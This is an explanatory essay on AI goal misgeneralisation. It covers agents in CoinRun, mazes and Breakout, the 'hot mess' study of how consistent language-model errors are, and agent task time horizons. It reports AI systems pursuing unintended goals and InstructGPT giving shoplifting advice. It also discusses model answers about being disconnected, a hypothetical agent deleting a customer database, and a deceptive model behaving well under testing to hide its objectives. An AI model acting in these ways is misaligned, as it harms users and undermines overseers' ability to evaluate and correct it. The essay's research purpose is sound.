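As with the red doors, the training data couldn't have prevented this. The coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, so a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end make the same moves and score 10. Adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't separate them. Which policy the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn with its network and learning algorithm, and Langosco and colleagues think moving right was probably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

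More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that if an agent's training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, the agent may optimise the different one in new conditions. The result gives no estimate of how often this will happen.

Suppose the developers move the coin in a fraction *p* of the training levels, and an agent that always heads right misses half of the moved coins. It then averages 10 × *p* × 0.5 fewer points per level than an agent that seeks the coin. At *p* = 2% the difference is only 0.1 points, yet Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further.

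An agent that can't see the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and found that their agents missed it less often than that, even when it had never moved in training. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found no sign of this influence. Their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or invisible.

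### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

In another maze, the training reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

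The third environment contains keys and chests. The agent scores only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no use, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

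### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found an unplanned case in an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The agent received rewards for correct visits and penalties for wrong ones. During training, a second player sometimes showed it the correct order, and the agent learned to follow this player and to remember the order after the player left.

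Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a player that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that player skilfully round the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could see its own past rewards, so in principle it had enough information to notice the mistake. When they turned its view upside down instead, its skill failed and it got stuck near the top of the map, which did much less damage than skilfully following the wrong player.

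An agent can also cause the change in conditions. Shah and colleagues gave an agent one point for each tree it chopped down in a small grid world that holds at most 10 trees. The chance of a new tree appearing at each step is about 29% with nine standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always raised its score. As it improved, it cleared every tree in most copies of the environment, then scored almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

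Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, showed a milder version of the same failure without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it first asked for the value of 6. It could clearly do the arithmetic, but every example had included a question to the user.

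A failure like this can be hard to tell apart from a badly chosen training objective. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice directly. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations. They also point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common goal misgeneralisation is.

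### When the skill fails

In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method of the time, on the standard game. They then tested A3C and their own system, the Schema Network, on altered versions of the game without further training. One version of A3C received only the screen image, and the other also received information about the objects in it.

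| Change to the game | A3C, screen only | A3C, with object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so we can't tell from the table how far its score fell. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports a similar comparison, in which A3C scored over 400 on the original game and at most 3 on altered ones. Retraining the network on an altered game didn't solve the problem, and what it had already learned sometimes hindered the retraining.

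It is hard to name another goal this agent was achieving. A person who could play Breakout would barely notice that the paddle had moved up a few pixels, but the agent had apparently learned to respond to particular pictures.

The Schema Network did better because it learned rules for how objects affect one another and then planned backwards from a reward. Kansky and colleagues trained it to predict the game, and its high scores were a by-product. Its success fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that coping with enough such changes requires a causal model. But the network had an advantage, because it was given the objects already identified and the games were deterministic.

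Another test is harder to classify. Bricks of six colours were worth +1 and bricks of two colours −1. In training, about a third of the bricks were negative and were scattered at random. In the test, all the positive bricks were on one side and all the negative ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the positive side and scored 5.8 on average. A3C showed no preference for either side, and averaged −3.8 when given only the screen and 1.6 when also given object information.

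A3C may have been unable to aim, or it may have learned only to keep hitting bricks, which earned an average of about a third of a point per brick in training. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What does wider training improve?

Whether skill and goal survive together depends on what varies in training. By training on CoinRun's 100,000 layouts, the agent learned to handle obstacles it had never seen, but it learned nothing about the coin because the coin was always at the wall. Langosco and colleagues note that without varied layouts, agents tend to memorise sequences of moves, and then their skill fails too. Training that varies everything except the link between a goal and its stand-in is therefore likely to produce an agent that skilfully pursues the stand-in.

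How much the goal's position must vary during training differs from case to case. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make their CoinRun agent seek it wherever it appeared. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner of the maze, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

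Another of Shah and colleagues' agents had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could collect shields for protection. It was trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training in 100-step episodes solved the problem.

In each of these cases the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for Alice and her friends. During the pandemic it might keep booking tables even though she would prefer video calls. Its developers could have trained it on examples of people avoiding restaurants, but only if they had thought to do so, and countless other features of the world also stayed the same during training.

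*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers choosing training levels by the agent's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. In the CoinRun calculation above, an agent that always heads right loses only 0.1 points on average, which is easy to overlook, but its regret is the full 10 points in a level where it misses the coin. A trainer who looks for the levels with the highest regret will therefore concentrate on the ones that expose the mistake. In a version of keys and chests, most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests separate the two goals, while most with 3 keys and 10 chests barely do. The method can't find a level that exposes the mistake if the level generator never produces one.

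Researchers at DeepMind trained agents on much more varied tasks in XLand, a 3D environment that generates both the worlds and the multiplayer games that agents play in them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that the agents could handle a wide range of games kept out of training and seldom failed completely. This supports the view that varied demands produce general competence, at least within one very large family of games.

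To score well on an unfamiliar game, an agent needs skill and must pursue what that game rewards. XLand's high scores therefore suggest that both skill and goal carried over, but a low score would not show which had failed. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) trained an agent on 65,536 tasks at once in a simpler, grid-based relative of XLand and told it the rules and goal of each. On 1,024 new tasks, the agent could solve the simple ones, though not optimally. Its score at the 20th percentile was close to zero, so telling an agent its goal does not ensure that it can achieve it.

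### Newer agents and language models

Most of these experiments used one round of training, whereas developers now train language models in several stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of a second stage in 108 maze agents. Twelve learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to reach one object and then another. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects of a pair in a new maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

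Nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, but the choices were largely consistent anyway. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, this model predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young left some pairs out when fitting the scores, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

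A later training objective doesn't simply replace an earlier one. After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals did share a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) simplified the yellow-line maze to remove differences between the objects other than colour and shape. Its agents usually favoured shape over colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow gem. Even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects in time there. Reaching an object was therefore weak evidence of skill, so the study plotted preferences and capabilities together.

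In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) cleanly separated a language model's skill from its use of that skill. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Each question was labeled A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the opposite. After this stage, the model used each name about half the time.

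Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. The questions under the two labels were identical, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B had the reverse effect. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

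This shows that more training can stop a language model from using a skill it still has. But refusing to answer is a goal only in a weak sense, and Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately installed both characters beforehand. They offer the result as proof that such failures are possible, and don't expect failures that arise naturally to look much like it.

### Goal or habit?

A sceptic can object that none of these agents has a goal. On this view, the CoinRun agent just has a habit of running right and jumping over things, and "it wants to reach the end" is only an observer's description. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. partly accept this. Neither group claims to have found a mesa-objective in Hubinger et al.'s sense, and Shah et al.'s definition doesn't require a goal inside the model.

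One way to tell a goal from a habit is to block the agent's usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same outcome. Langosco and colleagues ran a related test in CoinRun by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. It evidently wasn't aiming for the wall, but it could have been trying to get as far right as possible or running rightward out of habit. A better test would use an obstacle that the agent could pass only by first going a long way left.

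The maze comes closer to such a test. Each maze is new, and the route to the upper right corner often leads down or left. A mouse that only moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends, so we can predict the mouse's behaviour better by assuming it heads for the corner than by using any list of moves.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal version. For a path τ, they compared two probabilities:

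$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first probability averages over possible goals *R* and assumes that the system heads for its goal with some random errors. The second averages over devices *d*, which are fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of the system. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. If the first probability is higher, a goal explains the path better than a device does.

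On a 20 × 20 grid, paths that led reliably to the wrong square were about eight million times more likely if the system had a goal than if it was a device acting on simple habits. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had only a 7% chance of coming from an agent with a goal. But the researchers generated these paths themselves to imitate the two kinds of failure. The devices could see only the type of square they were facing, so the test didn't cover more sophisticated habits. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

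Another objection is that skill and goal can't be fully separated. In the discussion of *2-D Robustness*, one commenter pointed out that an observer can always redescribe a bad planner as a perfect planner with a strange goal. The commenter thought this went too far in practice, because people have other evidence, such as how a system behaves when retrained or prompted differently. Shah and colleagues use this kind of evidence in their definition, which counts a model as capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well. By that standard, the Breakout agent had lost its skill, since retraining didn't help.

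Skill and goals still overlap somewhat. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that set their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. Estimating this is itself a skill, so an agent may choose a bad target because it estimates poorly. Better estimates would then improve both its skill and its choice of goals.

Langosco and colleagues' agents, like most trained agents, would fail Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. The agents had no memory and chose each move from the current picture alone, so they couldn't detect a swap of the left and right controls in CoinRun. They would presumably keep pressing the button that used to move them right and end up against the left-hand wall. The mouse in the maze would be equally unable to adapt, however well it had found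 its way to the corner before.

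## Do the errors of more capable language models become more random or more systematic?

A mouse that runs to the same corner of every maze makes a consistent mistake. Language models often fail less consistently. Asked the same hard question ten times, a model may give four different answers, and no single goal would explain them all. It matters for the linkage claim which kind of failure remains as models improve. If the remaining failures are mostly consistent, a very competent model that goes wrong may resemble the mouse, skilfully pursuing something nobody intended, whereas a model whose failures are mostly random isn't pursuing anything in particular when it goes wrong.

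The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that the more intelligent an entity is, the less coherently it tends to behave, which is roughly the opposite of what the coherence arguments predict. He questioned the assumption that a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or institution. He observed that people are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they sabotage themselves and keep changing their goals. When the language models of the time behaved unexpectedly, their behaviour depended on small details of the prompt or on the random numbers used to choose each word, and almost never reflected a clear alternative goal.

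Sohl-Dickstein also doubts that training gives a system one fixed objective. People use trained models in situations where the training objective no longer applies. Reinforcement learning usually relies on out-of-date experience and on several networks that change together, so the objective may not be stable even during training.

### A survey of scientists

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody did both rankings.

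The more intelligent one group of raters considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. This held separately for living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. At the same estimated intelligence, the raters judged the models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this difference, because greater intelligence persists only in animals that use it to increase their fitness.

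The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The effect was larger than the statistical uncertainty, but the disagreement suggests that the raters may have understood the question differently. They had to judge how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique of later work on the theory, points out that these criteria differ. Someone with many unrelated interests is hard to describe with one simple goal but may pursue every interest effectively, whereas someone who repeatedly makes and breaks the same resolution is undermining a single goal.

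Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that clever entities may only look incoherent. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand fewer of its actions. The choice of organisations could also have produced part of the pattern. The ones that come to mind are mostly successful, and an organisation can succeed through clever staff or through unity of purpose. Successful organisations with less clever staff will therefore tend to be more unified, even if cleverness and unity are unrelated in organisations generally.

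The survey also didn't measure competence, because raters were asked to judge an entity's intelligence while ignoring, as far as possible, how effectively the entity uses it. Sohl-Dickstein himself notes that a more intelligent entity might be less coherent and still achieve more. He treats effectiveness as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40. The survey therefore gives some evidence about how scientists use the word "coherent", but very little about whether competent systems keep to their goals.

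### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements of language models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and the work came from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

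Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and a model answers 12 and then 14. Its average is 13, so its squared bias is 9. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and the variance add up to 10, which is the average of the two squared errors, 4 and 16.

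Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions *i* in a set:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i (\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i)}$$

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error is scatter. In the example above, it is 0.1.

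Error-incoherence is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the total error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04. Its error is 0.20 and its error-incoherence is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2. Suppose a larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. Its error is only 0.04, but its error-incoherence is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. The larger model has less bias and less variance, but is much more incoherent by this definition.

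For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version. The model assigns a probability *f* to each option, and *c* is the correct option:

$$E[-\ln f(c)] = -\ln \bar f(c) + E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\big]$$

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the bias, which is the error of the average prediction *f̄* (a geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1). The second is the variance, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each prediction is from that average. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the correct one a probability of 90% on one attempt and 10% on the next. Its error is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance. Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with a version based on squared errors.

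### Longer reasoning, less consistent mistakes

In their main tests, Hägele and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and software repairs from SWE-bench, which are checked by unit tests. The models also answered questions about their own attitudes, for example to being disconnected. For these questions, the researchers measured bias relative to the answer the question writers had labelled safe. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

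Their most consistent finding is that a model's errors were more incoherent on questions it reasoned about for longer. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions. When they removed the answer options from the attitude questions and compared the wording of the replies, the replies also generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt. This is poor evidence of a settled wish to stay switched on, though they chose the example because it was among the most variable.

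Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and found that the longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. So the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence, even though models do reason longer about harder questions and make more slips on them, which increases the share of the error that comes from slips.

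A model might reason for longer because it is already confused, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Another result supports this reading. When Hägele and colleagues used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think the extra reasoning may give a model more chance to correct itself. But they also counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, a possible sign of self-correction, and found no clear pattern.

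Combining several attempts reduced inconsistency much more reliably. With o4-mini on the science questions, Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 attempts. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the worked example, averaging three attempts would cut the variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. Averaging 30 would cut them to 0.001 and about 0.09, so nearly all the remaining error would be consistent. The method suits exam questions, but an agent can't average over several attempts when the first one does something irreversible, such as deleting a database.

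### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly in the hardest one.

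They repeated the comparison with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Error-incoherence on the hardest general-knowledge questions rose with size for Gemma but not for Llama. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that Gemma's error-incoherence fell with size in the other four groups of questions, and attributes some of Qwen3's upward trends to noise. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

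In a reply to the critique, Sohl-Dickstein reports a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of three settings. But those two are his earlier survey of opinions and an experiment with tiny models trained on an artificial task. In the third setting, which uses real language models, the results are mixed. The results do support his more modest claim that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors on a fixed task less incoherent.

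He then argues that more capable models will take on longer tasks, so their errors will become more incoherent overall. This depends on how the two effects combine, since a task that is long and hard for a weak model may be short and easy for a stronger one. The experiments used the frontier models of summer 2025, and the size comparisons stopped at much smaller models than developers can now train, so the trends may not hold for current models.

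### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test of whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They took transformers, the type of network behind language models, and trained them to imitate a simple program that finds the lowest point of a valley. The valley is a mathematical function of four variables:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

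The valley's lowest point is at *b*, and the matrix *A* determines its shape. Here it is long and narrow, and curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. The program takes short steps of fixed length in the direction of steepest descent. Hägele and colleagues generated 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps, wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits, and trained transformers to predict each step from the current position. The smallest transformer had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million.

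They then started each transformer from 4,096 different points and let it take 2,048 steps, continuing each time from wherever its own prediction had taken it. Bias here is how far the average final position was from the lowest point, and variance is how widely the final positions were scattered.

Larger transformers followed the correct path for longer. Their bias and variance both fell, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it over many steps. The smallest models had relatively little variance because they got stuck on the way.

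This resembles the difference between the CoinRun agent and the agent that couldn't play an altered version of Breakout, but the experiment doesn't reproduce the ambiguity in training that made the CoinRun agent go wrong. Every training example showed a path towards the correct point, so no other objective fitted the data equally well. A fairer test of which comes first would train models on paths that fit two objectives, then test them where those objectives differ. The critique makes a related objection, that the small models were biased because they lacked ability and not because they were inclined to go elsewhere, since a model can consistently stop short of the correct point without aiming for the place where it stops.

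The variance also has a different source than in the other tests. These transformers always chose the most likely next digit, so the same starting point would always lead to the same result. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one task.

### What the ratio leaves out

The most serious criticism of error-incoherence, already present in the worked example, is that it doesn't measure whether the consistent part of a model's error is harmful. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of this model's error is random, but the consistent remainder could still be harmful. Similarly, if a company's accountant makes thousands of random slips and one deliberate transfer to his own account, the high proportion of random errors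 shouldn't reassure the company.

Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would still be in a much better position, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. This would make it harder for the copies to work together towards something harmful. But this variation doesn't follow from the ratio alone, since a small error on a test may come from a rare situation in which every copy behaves badly in the same way.

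The ratio can also rise because a model improves. Suppose a model's code passes a certain unit test in a fraction *p* of attempts, and passing scores 1. The average score is *p*, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to 1 − *p*, so the error-incoherence is *p*. If the model improves from passing 10% of the time to passing 90% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This can't explain the finding about longer attempts at software repairs, because the longer attempts didn't score noticeably better. But a rise in the ratio with model size could just reflect greater success on tasks the smaller models nearly always failed.

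Bias also corresponds only loosely to pursuing a wrong goal, and variance to pursuing none. A student who has learned a false date will give the same wrong answer in every history exam, which counts as bias even though the student isn't trying to achieve anything by it. Even when a model picks one of four options at random, half its error counts as bias under the squared version of the measure, because its average answer is far from the correct one. According to the critique, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

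Conversely, skilful pursuit of a goal can count as variance. Suppose a delivery robot picks a wrong address at random each morning and then drives there expertly. Its error-incoherence may be high because its destinations vary, but each day it is as goal-directed as the mouse that runs to the corner. One of the researchers, commenting under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, agreed that they had measured only consistency between attempts. They hadn't studied whether the errors within a single attempt fit together, which may matter more for an agent that works alone for days.

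Another commenter there points out that the best strategy is sometimes to be unpredictable. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random can't be exploited, though the results will vary from game to game.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also objects that the experiments assume away deception. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, which is bias. That is true of the model's behaviour as a whole, but researchers can only measure the behaviour they observe, and a deceptive model would have reason to behave well in tests. If it answered every test question as well as it could, its only errors would be ordinary mistakes, which might well be random. In their revised summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues accept that the need for well-defined correct answers limits what they can say about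 hidden objectives.

A commenter in the same discussion gives the best defence of the experiments. If a system's skills carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does, it should mostly fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did. So if capable models fail erratically, that is some evidence that skills don't generally carry over better than goals. The commenter still thinks this is extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems.

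### Different causes of the same inconsistency

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that researchers should also separate errors by their cause. Suppose a programming agent deletes a customer database. The user may have told it several hours earlier not to touch the database, and it lost track of the instruction among the thousands of words that followed. If the user never gave that instruction, the agent may have failed to check whether the database was in use. Or it may have taken everything into account and still judged the deletion acceptable.

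The post suggests two tests. Researchers could repeat the relevant information just before the agent makes its decision and see whether it then behaves correctly. If it doesn't, they could give it an explicit way to ask for more information. Any errors that remained after both changes would be more likely to reflect what the agent values. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the incoherence in long tasks, but offers no data to support this.

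An agent that forgets an instruction has stopped pursuing part of its objective, even though no other goal has replaced that part, while an agent that never checks the database may be pursuing its objective faithfully with too little information. Error-incoherence alone isn't enough to distinguish these failures, because either may happen on only some attempts.

### What the researchers revised

After the criticism, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that parts of the blog post announcing the work were "sloppy" and took responsibility for them. He and his colleagues revised the post to clarify that they had measured the composition of errors, not their frequency or the consistency of successful attempts.

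*The Hot Mess of AI* has also changed. Its abstract in the ICLR 2026 conference listing states that models become more incoherent as they reason for longer. The April 2026 abstract makes this claim only about their failures, and renames the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". But the main text still uses the older wording in places, including in the summary of the finding about reasoning length.

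Hägele and colleagues originally claimed in their blog post that variance dominates on complex tasks. In the revised version, they say it dominates on long tasks and call this the most robust finding. The revised heading on model size calls the relationship inconsistent, though a caption below it still describes larger systems as "often more incoherent in their errors". They also replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with a paragraph on the limits of their method.

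Hägele and colleagues didn't withdraw their main forecast. In both abstracts, they predict that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their paper also contains a good reason for caution about this forecast. They divide a model's bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They believe their tasks had no meaningful deviation of the second kind, since a correct answer is exactly what the developers want. But they worry that where the training objective is badly chosen, this second part would come to dominate the bias as models improve. The smile-counting nanny, for example, would make fewer random mistakes but would continue to drug the children.

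### Are optimisers too rare for training to find?

Hägele and colleagues offer two reasons why errors should become less consistent, though they test neither. One is based on a language model being a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines, perhaps with some randomness, its next state. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero", so a system picked at random has zero chance of being one, just as a dart thrown at random at a square has zero chance of landing exactly on its diagonal. They conclude that nobody should expect an AI system to act as an optimiser without considerable effort to make it one.

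The critique answers with a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 argues that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers use training to search for useful systems rather than picking them at random. Sohl-Dickstein calls this response correct and says it is his point, because almost every interesting property takes hard work to build in. But then the measure-zero argument gives no reason to think that optimising is harder to achieve than grammar.

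The argument also applies only to perfect optimisers. A system that came close enough to optimising an objective would be just as useful, or as dangerous, and such systems would be less rare. The diagonal of a square has no area, for example, but about 2.8% of a square one metre across lies within a centimetre of it. In a space with many dimensions, the corresponding region would be a far smaller share, so a random search would still miss it, but training isn't a random search.

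The blog post adds that the number of constraints needed to guarantee steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it doesn't have to. Gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the steps are small enough, this one short rule makes progress on smooth problems with billions of dimensions.

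Sohl-Dickstein's better argument is that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error, but don't try to control how much of it is bias and how much is variance. Under a squared-error score, removing 0.01 of error from either source improves the score equally. Training therefore favours whichever is easier to reduce, which may differ between tasks. He expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of what they were trained to achieve, and asks only what their remaining failures will look like.

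The researchers' other reason is that variance accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. This is true, but bias accumulates too, and eventually faster. Suppose each step in a task adds an independent error with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After *n* steps, the squared bias is 0.0001*n*² and the variance is 0.01*n*. Variance makes up 91% of the expected squared error after 10 steps, half of it after 100 and 9% after 1,000. Without correction, even a slight bias would account for most of the error in a long enough task.

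Feedback reverses this. If the system removes half of its accumulated error before each step, its total error settles at about 0.014, and 97% of that is variance. This system scores far higher on error-incoherence than the one that drifted for 1,000 steps, but it stays much closer to its target.

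## Do language-model agents keep to their goals over long tasks?

Feedback matters even more when one uncorrected slip ruins the whole task, as it often does in programming. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 90% of the time. The first agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has the same chance at about 693 steps, so making a tenth as many mistakes lets an agent handle tasks about ten times as long.

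Repairing mistakes works as well as avoiding them. If an agent makes mistakes in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps contain an uncorrected mistake. It then completes 100 steps without an uncorrected mistake about 90% of the time, the same rate as an agent that makes mistakes in 0.1% of its steps and fixes none.

Losing the goal also counts as a slip. An otherwise flawless programmer with a 1% chance at each step of permanently losing the goal would finish only 37% of 100-step tasks. An agent that regularly completes long tasks therefore can't be losing its goal very often. This gives the linkage claim some direct support, at least for goals whose loss would lower the score.

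### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a software task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on each task, runs the agent on the same task six times, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes. It reports that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, but also because they improved at reasoning and using tools. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the results mostly fell within the earlier margins of error.

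METR's tasks can no longer measure the longest time horizons well. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

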